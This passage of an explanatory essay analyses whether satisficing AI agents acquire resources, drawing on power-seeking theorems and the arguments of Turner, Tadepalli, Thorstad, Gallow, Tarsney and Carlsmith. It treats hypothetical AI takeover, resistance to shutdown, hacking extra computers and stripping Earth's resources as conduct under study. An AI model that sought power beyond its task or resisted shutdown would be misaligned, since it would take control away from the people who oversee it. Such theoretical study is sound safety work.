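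An agent's skills are part of its endowment, so its comparative advantage affects what share of its good-enough plans involve gaining power. An AI that is excellent at chemistry and poor at persuasion can achieve a lot in a laboratory before it needs anyone's help, and its plans for gaining influence will often fail. Both facts reduce that share. Ngo didn't expect this to last. He wrote that systems will at some point be general enough to take over the world easily, even if that isn't what they do best. He and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether the first systems capable of decisive work would already have reached that point. Yudkowsky thought intelligence and agency were very strongly linked. Ngo was less sure, because evolution had pushed humans hard towards agency, and a machine might match their intellect without their agency.

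### Turner's objection

Turner objects to the word "most". To say that most successful plans are dangerous, one has to decide how much each plan counts, and he argues that any such weighting is an assumption about how AIs come up with plans and settle on one. Bensinger's version makes this assumption explicit by drawing plans according to length and throwing away the failures. An AI with an aversion to lying would end up with different plans. Turner uses "psychology" for everything that shapes an AI's choice of its next action, including its goals, rules of thumb and search algorithm, so a selection rule is part of an AI's psychology in this sense.

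A discussion in the comments on Arnold's dialogue had already come close to this. One commenter suggested that the argument was about most *simple* plans, because for every plan to build a powerful agent and hand it the problem, there is a much longer plan that lists the actions the agent would have taken. Someone pointed out in reply that "most" has no meaning for infinitely many plans until one chooses a measure over them, and that the measure introduces the preference for simplicity.

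According to Turner, people who place the danger in the task tacitly assume an agent that picks whichever plan is likeliest to work:

$$\pi^{*} = \arg\max_{\pi} P(\text{success} \mid \pi).$$

If that plan is dangerous, the agent adopts it anyway. An agent that rejects unsafe plans takes the best of the others and accepts a lower chance of success. The difference is the alignment tax:

$$\tau = \max_{\pi} P(\text{success} \mid \pi) \;-\; \max_{\pi\ \text{safe}} P(\text{success} \mid \pi).$$

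Suppose the plan most likely to cure a disease has a 90% chance of working, and the best safe plan has a 60% chance. Choosing the safe plan then lowers the chance of success by 30 percentage points. The size of that gap depends on the world, but whether an AI accepts the lower chance depends on how it chooses among plans.

A satisficer may be able to accept the safe plan's lower chance of success and still meet its threshold. If it requires a 50% chance of curing the disease, the safe plan's 60% is enough, and the other plan's extra 30 points give it no reason to prefer the other plan. If it requires 80%, it has to reject the safe plan. Raising the threshold above 60% therefore rules out the safe plan, much as raising a target above $V(e)$ rules out the plans that don't acquire resources. The two limits can be far apart, because a safe plan may acquire resources by buying them and a dangerous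 plan may acquire none.

Turner considers two extremes. If no successful plan is safe, the tax is at its maximum, and attempting the task is dangerous whatever the AI is like. He notes that Bensinger does not claim this about whole-brain emulation. If the tax is zero, any danger comes from how the AI chooses among plans. Between these extremes, the danger depends on both the tax and the AI.

A zero tax is not enough to make an agent safe, because the formula compares only the best plans. If a million dangerous plans and one safe plan all have a 90% chance of success, the tax is zero, yet an agent that takes the first good-enough plan it finds will almost certainly take a dangerous one. Turner has in mind a case where safe plans are also easy to find. Wentworth's fourth step is about the difficulty of finding safe plans, which the tax does not measure.

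Turner allows that a weaker claim may be true, namely that training a system hard for success might, by default, make it choose in a way that favours dangerous plans, largely because there are so many of them. This is a conjecture about what training produces, so experiments can provide evidence about it. He takes a similar view of the argument that companies will deploy the most successful AIs because those make the most money. That argument is about economic competition, and so about who is willing to give up success for safety.

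### Finding a rare safe plan

If safe plans are rare, an agent or its developers need a way to pick them out. In the comments on Arnold's dialogue, one participant doubted that it mattered much whether good plans were 1% of the total or one in ten billion. Singling out a good plan takes about 7 bits of information in the first case and 33 in the second, because the information needed is the logarithm of the plan's rarity. The participant proposed training a model to imitate people's judgments of plans to guide the search.

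A sceptic replied that the judgments could take too much time. If a person needs ten hours to evaluate a plan, and one plan in ten billion is good, finding the first good one would take about 11 million years of work on average. The proposer answered that people can learn something from comparing bad plans. Researchers had trained a system to do a backflip by asking people which of two attempts looked more like one, starting long before any attempt succeeded. The proposer thought the real requirement was more likely to be between 1,000 and 100,000 bits than 33, but expected the obstacles to be matters of engineering and cost. The sceptic still doubted that being able to recognize a good answer generally makes it feasible to find one.

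Mistakes in judging plans become more serious as safe plans become rarer. Suppose a reviewer approves every good plan and, by mistake, one harmful plan in a million. If there are 100 harmful plans for each good one, the approved plans include 10,000 good ones for each harmful one. If there are $10^{50}$ harmful plans for each good one, the approved plans include $10^{44}$ harmful ones for each good one. Nine independent reviews with the same error rate would restore the first ratio. But the commenter who raised the problem warned that reviews are not independent, because a plan that deceives one reviewer is more likely to deceive the next. Turner's comparison doesn't address this problem, since he assumes for the sake of argument that the safety constraint is correct.

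For some tasks, a complete plan would be too large to review. Nate Soares of MIRI pointed out that a biologist chooses each experiment based on earlier results, so a plan written in advance would need a response to every possible series of results. With ten possible results per experiment, a plan for twenty experiments would have $10^{20}$ branches. The practical alternative is a plan that includes a reasoner, which examines the results as they arrive and decides what to do next. Soares concluded that asking an oracle for plans doesn't avoid the alignment problem, because someone still has to align the reasoner. His point also supports Turner's, since no one can judge such a plan without knowing how its reasoner chooses. Soares allowed that curing cancer might not need a reasoner, if a huge amount of fast trial and error would be enough.

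### How much the choice can change

A commenter on Turner's post accepted that an AI's design matters in principle but thought the objection proved too little. The commenter compared the problem to closing a sliding door between two equal containers of gas. Someone who tries to shut it with more than 55% of the particles on the left will fail, and a good first explanation is that very few arrangements of the particles put that many on the left. In principle, a device could track the particles and move the door fast enough to let them through in only one direction, but the explanation still holds for a person closing an ordinary door. Likewise, showing that an AI could favour safe plans doesn't show that the AIs people actually build will do so.

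The comparison works because the imbalance is so extreme. With 100 particles, more than 55% would be on the left about one time in seven. With 10,000, that would happen less than once in $10^{23}$ tries. It also works because closing a door in the ordinary way favours neither side. Developers, by contrast, train AI systems partly on what their plans contain, although the training may fail. The critic took no position on whether AI resembles the gas, and asked only for better arguments. Turner replied that it is still wrong to blame the set of programs *instead of* the way people generate them. The critic answered that blaming the set is reasonable if everyone understands that this assumes a default weighting, such as one favouring short programs.

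The odds formula for good-enough plans shows when the default weighting matters. Suppose an agent's selection rule affects only how often it considers plans that acquire resources. One agent considers them 10% of the time and another 90% of the time. If such plans are twice as likely as the others to reach the threshold, they make up 18% of the first agent's good-enough plans and 95% of the second's. If they are a thousand times as likely, the shares are 99.1% and 99.99%, and the share falls below half only for an agent that considers them less than 0.1% of the time. The claim about "most plans" therefore holds for many kinds of agent if the difference in success rates is large enough, though an agent that deliberately looks for a plan without acquisition can still pick one if it exists.

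When a goal requires more resources than the agent starts with, every successful plan involves acquiring some. Turner's objection doesn't apply to these goals, because a claim about every plan doesn't depend on how the plans are weighted. The selection rule then determines only whether the agent attempts the goal, how much it acquires and by what means. An equally strong claim about harm would have to show that a goal has no safe plan at all. Wentworth's character doesn't claim this about curing cancer, since he says the hard part is finding a good plan.

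## What do the power-seeking theorems say about satisficers?

The argument from difficulty counts plans, so its conclusion depends on how much weight each plan gets. The power-seeking theorems count goals instead. They describe how often an agent with a fixed set of options chooses one that brings power as its goal varies. An early theorem, published by Alexander Turner and colleagues in 2021, covered only agents that choose optimally. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) proved a result that also covers agents that don't, including satisficers.

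### The three-outcome case

A threshold leaves open which good-enough option a satisficer takes. Turner and Tadepalli settle this by chance: their satisficer picks uniformly at random among the options at or above its threshold. Let $C$ be the finite set of options, $X$ a part of it and $u$ the utility function. At threshold $t$, the chance that the agent picks something from $X$ is

$$P_t(X \mid u) = \frac{|\{x \in X : \mathbb{E}[u \mid x] \ge t\}|}{|\{c \in C : \mathbb{E}[u \mid c] \ge t\}|}.$$

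If no option reaches the threshold, the chance is zero.

Turner and Tadepalli's running example is the video game Pac-Man. A ghost kills Pac-Man if he goes left, but if he goes right, he survives and can end up with either a cherry or an apple. Staying alive counts as power because it gives him a choice of outcomes, while dying requires no power. Suppose the three outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order. The six possible orders, or permutations, form what they call the orbit of the utility function. The table shows the satisficer's chance of choosing a fruit under each permutation.

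| Utility of death | Utility of cherry | Utility of apple | Threshold 0 | Threshold 5 | Threshold 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | 2/3 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | 2/3 | 1 | 1 |
| **Average** | | | **2/3** | **2/3** | **2/3** |

At a threshold of 0, all three outcomes are good enough, and two of them are fruit. At 5, two outcomes qualify: both fruits if death is worth 0, and otherwise death and one fruit. At 10, only the best outcome qualifies, so the satisficer behaves like a maximizer. Averaged over the possible ways of assigning values to the outcomes, the chance of choosing fruit is two thirds at each threshold.

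The same reasoning works for any number of outcomes. Across all permutations, each outcome has each utility equally often, so on average the agent is equally likely to pick any outcome. If 99 outcomes out of 100 require power, the average chance of choosing power is 99% for any threshold that at least one outcome reaches.

### Retargetability

Turner and Tadepalli's theorem applies to decision procedures that are retargetable. Roughly, a procedure is retargetable from a set of outcomes $A$ to another set $B$ if, whenever it favours $A$ (is more likely to choose from $A$ than from $B$), changing its parameters can make it favour $B$. Here the parameter is the utility function. The full theorem requires $n$ permutations that each turn every $A$-favouring function in the orbit into a $B$-favouring one. The resulting functions must all be different and belong to the set of utility functions under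 consideration. If these conditions hold, at least $n$ times as many functions in the orbit favour $B$ as favour $A$.

The proof is a counting argument. Suppose $k$ functions in the orbit favour $A$. Applying the first permutation to them gives $k$ different functions that favour $B$. Each further permutation gives another $k$ that the earlier ones did not produce, so $n$ permutations give at least $nk$ functions that favour $B$. In the Pac-Man case with a threshold of 10, two functions favour death. Swapping the utilities of death and the cherry turns them into two functions that favour fruit, and swapping death and the apple gives two more, so four functions favour fruit and two favour death. At thresholds of 0 and 5, no function favours death, so the inequality holds automatically.

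In an appendix, Turner and Tadepalli prove that the result applies to every decision rule that depends only on the expected utilities of the options. These rules include maximizing expected utility, minimizing it, satisficing, and drawing a few options at random and taking the best. The result requires the set $B$ to contain $n$ copies of $A$, meaning that $n$ different swaps of outcomes each turn $A$ into a part of $B$ while leaving the agent's full set of options unchanged. It doesn't apply to an agent that always chooses death, whatever its utility function, because that agent is not retargetable.

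### Why difficulty drops out

In the Pac-Man case, the utility of death corresponds to $V(e)$, the best the agent can do without power. If it is below the threshold, the agent can't reach its goal without power, so the satisficer always chooses a fruit. As the threshold rises from 0 to 5 to 10, the fraction of permutations where this happens rises from zero to one third to two thirds. In the remaining permutations, the chance of choosing a fruit falls from two thirds to a half to zero. These changes cancel exactly, so the average chance of choosing a fruit stays at two thirds. The difficulty of the goal therefore affects what the agent does under a particular utility function, but not the average across permutations.

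In one example, much like the six-step model, an agent can produce any whole number of units from 1 to 32 and has to invest to produce more than 6. If it picks at random among the outputs that meet its target, it invests 81% of the time with a target of 1 unit (26 of 32 outputs), 90% with a target of 4, and 100% with a target of 7. But averaged over every way of shuffling the utilities among the outputs, the chance of investing is 81% at every threshold. Some shuffles make the smallest outputs the most valuable, and a demanding threshold then leaves only outputs that need no investment.

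Resource acquisition therefore depends on difficulty only if the outcomes that meet demanding thresholds are disproportionately ones the agent must gain power to reach. This is usually true of goals that call for a large quantity of something, but not of the nurse's goal of watching a patient for every available hour. Turner and Tadepalli's theorem can't distinguish these goals because it treats all outcomes symmetrically.

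The theorems' satisficer is also a counterexample to the claim that good-enough plans for easy goals mostly avoid acquiring resources. It invests 81% of the time even when the goal is only a single unit, because most of the outputs it could choose need investment. But this result depends on its selection rule. Suppose Pac-Man instead accepts death whenever death is good enough, and goes for a fruit only when it isn't. His average chance of choosing a fruit is zero at a threshold of 0, one third at 5 and two thirds at 10. The theorem doesn't cover this agent, because its choice depends on which outcomes need power as well as on their utilities.

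The theorem also doesn't cover cases where power outcomes are harder to reach. Suppose Pac-Man's attempts to get a fruit succeed only half the time, and he dies otherwise. The symmetry fails because swapping death with the cherry would turn the option of certain death into the option of a certain cherry, which he doesn't have. The random satisficer's average chance of trying for a fruit is now two thirds at a threshold of 0 and 72% at 5. At 10 it is zero, because a gamble on a fruit is worth at most 7.5. Turner and Tadepalli distinguish choosing a random outcome from acting at random, just as driving to a random destination differs from turning the steering wheel randomly. Their satisficer always reaches the outcome it chooses. They argue, using the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, that better learning algorithms can reach more outcomes and so tend to be more retargetable.

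Turner and Tadepalli acknowledge that their results do not prove that anyone will build an AI that seeks power against human interests. For instance, the AI might share those interests, or its decisions might not be retargetable. In 2023, Turner added a note to his earlier post on optimal agents, *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, calling it "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment" because it gave an unrealistic picture of what reward does in training. He wrote that his later work with Tadepalli treats reward more realistically.

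### Regions that yield resources

In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, which doesn't average over goals, regions of the world yield resources that expand what the agent can do elsewhere, so the difficulty of a goal can matter directly. They illustrate this with a "Bit Universe", in which each region is a row of bits. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which destroys the bit and yields one unit of energy. It can also spend one unit of energy to flip a 0 to a 1 or the reverse. It wants as many 1s as possible, and may value them more in some regions than in others.

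Suppose the agent is indifferent to one region of eight bits and places equal value on other regions, which contain six 1s and ten 0s in total. If it leaves the first region alone, it can burn five of the 0s and use the energy to flip the other five, which gives it eleven 1s. If it also burns all eight bits in the first region, as a maximizer would, it can reach fifteen. A satisficer that needs eleven 1s or fewer can leave the first region alone. To reach twelve, it has to burn two of that region's bits, and each additional 1 requires burning two more, up to all eight for a target of fifteen.

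Benson-Tilsen and Soares's maximizer is certain to leave a region alone only in a few circumstances, such as when taking the region's resources would use up more than they are worth, or when the agent values the region's present state highly enough. As before, $u$ is the best the agent can achieve elsewhere without the region's resources. If changes to the region could matter to the agent by at most $\Delta$, it is certain to take resources from the region when a cheap lunch there would let it achieve more than $u + \Delta$ elsewhere. An agent that cares about a region may still disturb it. In the Bit Universe, an agent that values 1s in a region leaves at most one 0 there and flips or burns all the others.

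Caring about a region protects it even less if the agent is a satisficer. Suppose leaving a region alone gives an agent 90 units of utility from elsewhere and 20 from the region itself, for a total of 110. Stripping the region gives the agent 105 from elsewhere and nothing from the region. A maximizer leaves the region alone, because 110 is more than 105. A satisficer with a threshold of 100 might do either, because both totals are above 100.

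Benson-Tilsen and Soares doubt that the difficulty of taking Earth's resources would deter a powerful agent. They estimate that sunlight provides around 10<sup>7</sup> joules per square metre of land per day, and that living matter stores another 10<sup>8</sup> joules per square metre. They also deny that the far greater supply of energy in space would keep Earth safe, since a maximizer would want both. That reasoning doesn't apply to a satisficer that can reach its threshold using solar panels in the asteroid belt. Such an agent doesn't need Earth's energy, although its selection rule might still lead it to take some. Benson-Tilsen and Soares suggest limited optimization as one way to avoid the danger, but they are unsure that satisficing would be safe, since one sure way to satisfice is to build another powerful agent to do the job.

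### Useful to have and rational to pursue

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, draws the same distinction as Thorstad between what would help an agent and what it will pursue, but he stresses what the agent would give up in the pursuit. Being a billionaire might help Gallow achieve many things, but becoming one would take more time than the money is worth to him. Similarly, a superintelligent agent that only wants to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to hoard resources, since that would delay the milk.

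The distinction applies even more clearly to a satisficer that can already reach its threshold, because it doesn't need the extra resources. But the milk example depends on the phrase "as soon as possible". Any delay makes a maximizer do worse, while a satisficer that only has to deliver the milk by Friday can spend the week gathering resources and still succeed. The distinction largely disappears for goals beyond the agent's current means, because the agent has to acquire resources to reach its threshold, unless acquiring them would set it back so much that no plan is good enough.

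Some people have told Gallow that a superintelligence will be more willing to acquire resources because doing so will have few downsides for it. Gallow answers that a downside is something an agent doesn't want, so this assumes something about the agent's desires. The reply is weaker when acquiring resources uses up something the goal itself requires. If the task is to translate 1,000 pages in a week, for example, the time needed to rent extra processors counts against the deadline whatever else the agent wants, and a more capable agent might need less time.

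Gallow also considers a maximizer whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. In a one-off choice between two acts, this agent is equally likely to prefer either, even if one acquires resources. Gallow finds that random desires create no general bias towards resources or survival, but that they do favour acts that leave less to chance and acts that allow more choices later. In many decisions, they also favour keeping one's present desires.

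The bias towards more choices is close to what Turner and Tadepalli found. In one of Gallow's examples, an agent sees a different prize each day and can either take it, which ends the game, or wait. Suppose there are ten prizes and the agent is equally likely to prefer any of them. A maximizer that knows all ten in advance waits on the first day 90% of the time, and a satisficer that chooses at random among the good-enough prizes does the same on average. But a satisficer that takes the first good-enough prize, like Simon's house seller, waits on the first day only if that day's prize falls short. It waits 20% of the time if it finds 80% of prizes good enough, and 95% of the time if it finds only 5% good enough, so its tendency to keep its options open does increase with difficulty.

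Keeping options open can be dangerous for the agent. Gallow imagines an agent that can either choose safety, which ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette, after which it faces the same choice if it survives. With at most five rounds, there are six plans, and only one chooses safety immediately. If the threshold is low enough for all six to qualify, Turner and Tadepalli's satisficer plays at least one round with probability 5/6. Defenders of instrumental convergence can reply that in practice resources and survival often bring more choices. Gallow accepts that gaining resources or surviving may coincide with having more choices in particular decisions, but the theorem does not establish how often this happens.

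### From seeking power to causing a catastrophe

Thorstad argues that even if power is useful, the 2021 theorem for optimal agents does not show that agents would pursue enough of it to disempower humanity. Turner and his colleagues suggested that their results about avoiding shutdown extend to accumulating resources at other agents' expense. Thorstad points out that this was a conjecture, and that resisting shutdown is mainly a way for an agent *already* seeking power to keep going. The results for satisficers do not show that agents would pursue that much power either, since Pac-Man seeks power only in the sense of staying alive.

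How much power an agent seeks is especially important for satisficers. In the Bit Universe example, a satisficer with a target of twelve needs only two bits from the neighbouring region, while a maximizer takes all eight. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make the related point that an AI might want power without wanting it strongly enough to seek human extinction, just as states seek power without obliterating all their rivals. But a satisficer can do great harm without a strong desire for power if its threshold is far beyond its means, or if its selection rule permits it to acquire more than it needs.

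Thorstad also challenges the way the theorems count outcomes. He imagines replacing an agent's shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can move among but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the 2021 theorem implies that most reward functions make entering it at least as good as staying in the outside world. If that is a reliable prediction, developers have an easy way to make agents safe. If agents would instead treat all the dream states as much the same, then we can learn little about shutdown by counting states either.

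Turner and Tadepalli's satisficer is just as sensitive to how we divide up the outcomes. If there are ten kinds of death instead of one, alongside the cherry and the apple, its average chance of choosing a fruit drops from two thirds to one sixth. A defender can reply that people build AI for results in the outside world, such as a vaccine, which counting sheep can't produce. That is a good answer for a particular goal, but it requires giving up the symmetry between outcomes and knowing which ones are valuable. Benson-Tilsen and Soares's argument doesn't depend on counting outcomes, so Dreamland doesn't affect it.

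Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, criticises their model on other grounds. He writes that it is no surprise that an agent that cares nothing for humanity would treat people badly. The model also doesn't explain why designers would give the human region a low weight when they could give it a high one. A high weight might restrain a maximizer, but a satisficer with a low threshold could strip the region anyway. Thorstad also suggests that an agent estimate the probability that people would judge an act morally non-catastrophic, and ignore acts for which that probability is too low. This would suit satisficers better than a high weight because it gives them a second threshold to meet, though a mistaken estimate could still let a catastrophic act through.

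Thorstad's most general objection is that permuting an agent's values doesn't reveal what that agent will do. Suppose he values helping an old lady across the road at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping these values would make him a robber, but he could not easily have turned out that way. Adding blackmail at −150 and murder at −500 creates many more permutations that favour crime, but doesn't make him much more likely to commit a crime. The argument is less reassuring for a satisficer with the same values. With a threshold of 0, it can only help her. With a threshold of −120, robbery is also good enough, and a satisficer that picks at random between the two acceptable options robs her half the time. All the danger comes from the threshold and the selection rule, since the values haven't changed.

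Defenders can answer that permutations represent uncertainty about which goals training will produce. Turner and Tadepalli's theorem allows for this, since it can be restricted to a set of plausible utility functions. If training could never produce the swapped values, they are not in the set, and the theorem gives no reason to expect a robber. The dispute is then about which goals training is likely to produce, which the theorem doesn't determine. Tarsney partially defends instrumental convergence in response to both Gallow and Thorstad, but the agents he considers are maximizers. An agent that needs only enough to reach its threshold may have no use for near-absolute power.

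## Does more capability make resource acquisition less likely or more likely?

A more capable agent can do more with what it already has, so it needs extra resources less. It may also be better at getting and using extra resources, which makes acquiring them more worthwhile. Whether a gain in capability makes acquisition more or less likely depends on which of these skills improves.

### Skill at the task and skill at acquiring means

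In the six-step model, an agent's skill at the task is its starting capacity, and its skill at acquiring means is the factor by which each investment multiplies that capacity. The table shows the effect of improving either skill. Its third column gives the lowest target for which an agent that wants to finish in the fewest steps strictly prefers to invest.

| Agent | Most it can produce without investing | Fewest-steps agent invests from | Most it can produce by investing |
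|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6 | 4 | 32 |
| Starting capacity doubled | 12 | 7 | 64 |
| Each investment triples capacity | 6 | 3 | 243 |
| Both changes | 12 | 5 | 486 |

With double the starting capacity, an agent produces 6 in three steps of work. Investing first also takes three steps to reach 6, so it saves no time until the target is 7. If the starting capacity stays at 1 but each investment triples capacity, investing once and then working once produces 3 in two steps, while work alone takes three.

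An agent with both improvements starts investing at a target of 5, slightly higher than the original agent's threshold. If its starting capacity instead rises by only a quarter and each investment triples its capacity, it starts investing at a target of 3. This agent is better than the original at everything, but it acquires resources for easier goals than the original does.

If an agent invests only when it has to, greater skill at the task is the only kind of capability that affects whether it invests. Doubling its starting capacity raises the target at which it first has to invest from 7 to 13. Making each investment triple capacity instead of doubling it leaves that threshold at 7, but can reduce how much the agent acquires above it. For example, reaching a target of 11 takes two investments that each double capacity, raising it to 4, or one that triples it, raising it to 3.

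Skill at the task matters even for agents that choose their steps at random. The cautious agent, which invests with probability 1/10 at each step, always invests before it succeeds at a target of 7. With double the starting capacity, it invests in only 34% of its successes, because four steps of work are now enough. Tripling doesn't help it succeed without investing, but it makes runs with investments more likely to succeed. The coin-tossing agent's overall chance of success at a target of 7 rises from 69% to 81%.

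The game that Demaine and colleagues analysed has the same two components. By their rule, a player who makes 1 cookie per second saves time by buying an item that costs 10 cookies and adds 1 cookie per second only if the target is above 20 cookies. Doubling the player's own rate raises that threshold to 30. Doubling what the item adds instead lowers it to 15, and halving only the item's price lowers it to 10.

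The two skills are not fully separate in this game, because the player buys items with the cookies it makes. A player who makes 2 cookies per second can buy the first item in half the time it takes a player who makes 1. Without buying anything, the faster player would reach its break-even target of 30 cookies in 15 seconds, while the slower player would reach its target of 20 in 20 seconds. So the faster player starts buying items for goals that would take it less time to reach without them. The same may be true of any agent that can sell its work, since being good at the task also helps it pay for more resources.

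Acquisition can also become harder as an agent acquires more. In the real game, each copy of an item costs 15% more than the last. With these rising prices, the slower player should buy four items instead of eight to reach a target of 100 cookies, and will finish in about 44 seconds instead of 38.

### Which means are worth having

Extra resources are valuable only to an agent that can use them. In *Robustness and Resource Control*, Levinstein and Rushing (2023) give the example of getting to work on time, for which a car is much more useful to someone who can drive. They also describe someone who wants a sandwich, has the ingredients at home, and can make it without first getting into a stronger position.

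Levinstein and Rushing distinguish control of resources that matter to humanity from robustness, the ability to reach a goal even when circumstances change. A traveller with money for a taxi has a more robust plan than one who depends on the bus. They expect capable AI systems to seek robustness, but whether that leads to control of resources depends on the goal and on what else the system can do. For example, an AI with internet access but no body might want people around to trade with, while an AI that needed large amounts of a raw material that people also need would be much more dangerous.

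Time also limits what an agent can use. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives the example of an AI that has to finish a coding task in ten minutes. Hacking into more computers might help, but the AI may not have time to do it and then benefit, though a system that hacks faster might have time. Whether a deadline is short enough to rule out acquiring resources therefore depends on how good the agent is at acquiring them.

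In a discussion of his post *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking*, Carlsmith quotes his 2021 argument that less capable systems find power harder to get, keep and use, so they have more reason to cooperate with people and make do with what people give them. He compares this with human ambition. For most people, trying to found a billion-dollar company isn't worth the effort, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. Their goals are the same in both cases, but picking up the cheque takes much less effort.

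A commenter there objected that easy resource acquisition needn't be worthwhile. An AI able to take over the world could also grow rich through trade and law, and the advantage of takeover over trade might shrink as takeover becomes easier. If even a small downside outweighed that advantage, a maximizer would choose trade. A satisficer could settle for trade as long as it met the threshold, though its selection rule might still permit takeover.

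Carlsmith's later essay compares an AI's best "rogue" option, meaning one that seeks power in ways its designers did not intend, with its best alternative. The comparison covers how satisfied the AI would be without going rogue, how likely it is to succeed, what it would gain, how much it dislikes the steps involved, and how bad failure would be. If an AI can take over very easily and in many ways, most of these factors stop mattering, because failure is hardly a concern and the AI can probably find a route it doesn't mind. A maximizer would then go rogue even if it only slightly preferred having taken over. Without such easy routes, Carlsmith thinks one has to examine the AI's options and motives in detail.

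Greater capability could also reduce acquisition that serves no purpose. Thorstad discusses a simple agent that learned to open chests with keys. When keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. He expects more capable systems, trained in a wider range of situations, to make fewer mistakes like this, and notes that current language models can explain why hoarding the keys is a mistake. An agent that can explain a mistake may still make it, but one that can tell when it has enough keys has the information it needs to stop.

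### When acquisition comes within reach

A system can't acquire resources if it never discovers how. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* illustrates this with *Montezuma's Revenge*, an adventure game in which the player collects items. Turner and Tadepalli consider rewards that give a fixed value to each item the player holds at the end. DQN, a learning algorithm published in 2015, never learns to leave the first room under any of these rewards, so changing the values can't make it fetch anything from another room.

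Turner and Tadepalli then consider a learner that can explore three more rooms. In the first room, it can finish with nothing or with a key. By leaving, it can also finish with a sword, or with both. If it stays in the first room for the key, swapping the values of the key and the sword makes it leave for the sword. They expect Go-Explore, an algorithm designed for thorough exploration, to be even easier to redirect, because it can probably discover most of the level.

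Now suppose both learners in the example are satisficers that pick at random among the good-enough endings, and that the key is worth 2 and the sword 5. With a threshold of 2, the weak learner has only one good-enough ending, the key, so it stays. The stronger learner has three, and two of them require leaving, so it leaves two thirds of the time. The goal is equally easy for both, and their skill at fetching the key hasn't changed. With a threshold of 5, the weak learner has no good-enough ending, and the stronger one always leaves.

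In 2022, Turner and Tadepalli argued that the learning agents of the time were safe because of the same kind of inability. Those agents could not learn the complex sequences of actions needed to resist shutdown, and the theorems gave no reason to think they lacked the incentive to resist.

Turner makes a similar prediction about agents in the block-based game Minecraft that are rewarded for reaching different areas within a million blocks of the starting point. He expects poorly trained agents to wander near the start whatever their target. Better-trained agents should tend to tame a horse quickly and travel through the Nether, a region where moving one block is equivalent to moving eight in the ordinary world. Turner notes that his theorems don't technically cover Minecraft, so the example is only an illustration.

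The prediction relies on most targets being far away. Only about 1% of the area lies within 100,000 blocks of the start, so an agent with a randomly chosen target nearly always has a long journey. If the target is 50 blocks away, a competent agent can just walk. The effect of capability also depends on which skill improves, because an agent that walks faster needs a horse less, while one that is better at taming horses has more reason to get one.

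AI systems have since become much better at Minecraft. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (2026) describes a group of agents built on a Google model, and cites another AI agent's run that defeated the Ender Dragon, the game's final boss, in September 2026. The usual route to the dragon passes through the Nether, so agents can now use the means in Turner's example. But going there is part of beating the game, so these results do not show whether agents would go there for other goals. A test would give agents of different skill the same near and distant targets, and record which agents go to the Nether.

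### Ranking options by power

These examples concern particular environments, but Tarsney asks more generally when an agent with unknown goals will choose the option that gives it more power. He represents the agent's choices as a tree that ends in a finite set of outcomes. At each point in the tree, the agent can bring about certain lotteries (probability distributions over outcomes), and a wider range of lotteries means more power. He draws the agent's utility function at random, with no bias towards any outcome.

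Tarsney defines four ways in which option $A$ can give more power than option $B$:

- **Inclusion.** $A$ makes available every lottery that $B$ does, and some others. A random maximizer is more likely to choose $A$ than $B$, but isn't certain to.
- **Interiority.** $A$ expands the available lotteries in every direction. A random maximizer is practically certain to choose $A$. Tarsney suggests that money, energy and computing power can have roughly this effect.
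- **Permuted inclusion.** $A$ includes all of $B$'s lotteries, and some others, once we relabel the outcomes. A random maximizer is at least as likely to choose $A$ as $B$, but may be no more likely.
- **Permuted interiority.** After relabelling, $B$'s lotteries lie strictly inside $A$'s. A random maximizer is more likely to choose $A$, but again isn't certain to.

Inclusion and interiority rarely apply to real choices, because real choices involve trade-offs. Relabelling outcomes allows more comparisons but makes them less informative. In one of Tarsney's examples, option $B$ gives a 1/2 chance of outcome 1, a 1/3 chance of outcome 2 and a 1/6 chance of outcome 3. Option $A$ offers a choice between two lotteries. One swaps the chances of outcomes 1 and 2, and the other gives outcome 2 an even higher chance. $A$ has more power by permuted inclusion, but an agent chooses it only if it prefers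 outcome 2 to outcome 1, and that preference is no more likely than the reverse.

Tarsney also proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of options and still predict which one a random agent is more likely to choose. For example, suppose an agent faces ten possible outcomes and has two options. The first lets it rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. The second lets it raise any one outcome to a 25% chance, leaving the others at 1/12 each. If the agent is easy to please, with nine good outcomes and one bad, the first option guarantees success and the second gives a 92% chance. If it is hard to please, with only one good outcome, the first option gives an 11% chance and the second gives 25%. Which option is more powerful therefore depends on how easy the agent is to please.

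A satisficer's choice, unlike that of Tarsney's maximizers, also depends on the success rate it requires. If nine outcomes are good and the agent requires a 90% success rate, either option is enough. If it requires 95%, it has to choose the option that rules out the bad outcome. If only one outcome is good, either option is enough for a required rate of 10%, but at 20% the agent has to choose the option that raises the good outcome's chance.

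Tarsney's result about interiority weakens in the same way, since a satisficer has to choose the more powerful option only if the other falls short of its threshold. It is still true for a satisficer that gaining options without giving anything up never puts a reachable threshold out of reach.

Incompleteness matters less for an agent that might gain absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No maximizer can do better than having absolute power, whatever its goal, and near-absolute power is nearly as good. He makes exceptions for agents whose prospects are already very desirable and for cases where seeking power has large downsides for the agent. He thinks instrumental convergence may have relatively little predictive value in a world of many strong competitors.

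A satisficer's prospects only need to be good enough for the exception to apply. Suppose an agent can expect 0.6 from its present means, or it can gamble on absolute power, with a payoff of 1 if the gamble succeeds and 0 if it fails. A maximizer gambles once its chance of success exceeds 60%. A satisficer with a threshold of 0.7 has no acceptable plan until its chance reaches 70%, and then it has to gamble. With a threshold of 0.5, it never has to gamble, but gambling becomes acceptable once its chance reaches 50%. Depending on how it chooses among acceptable plans, it might therefore take a risk that a maximizer would refuse.

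### Need and opportunity

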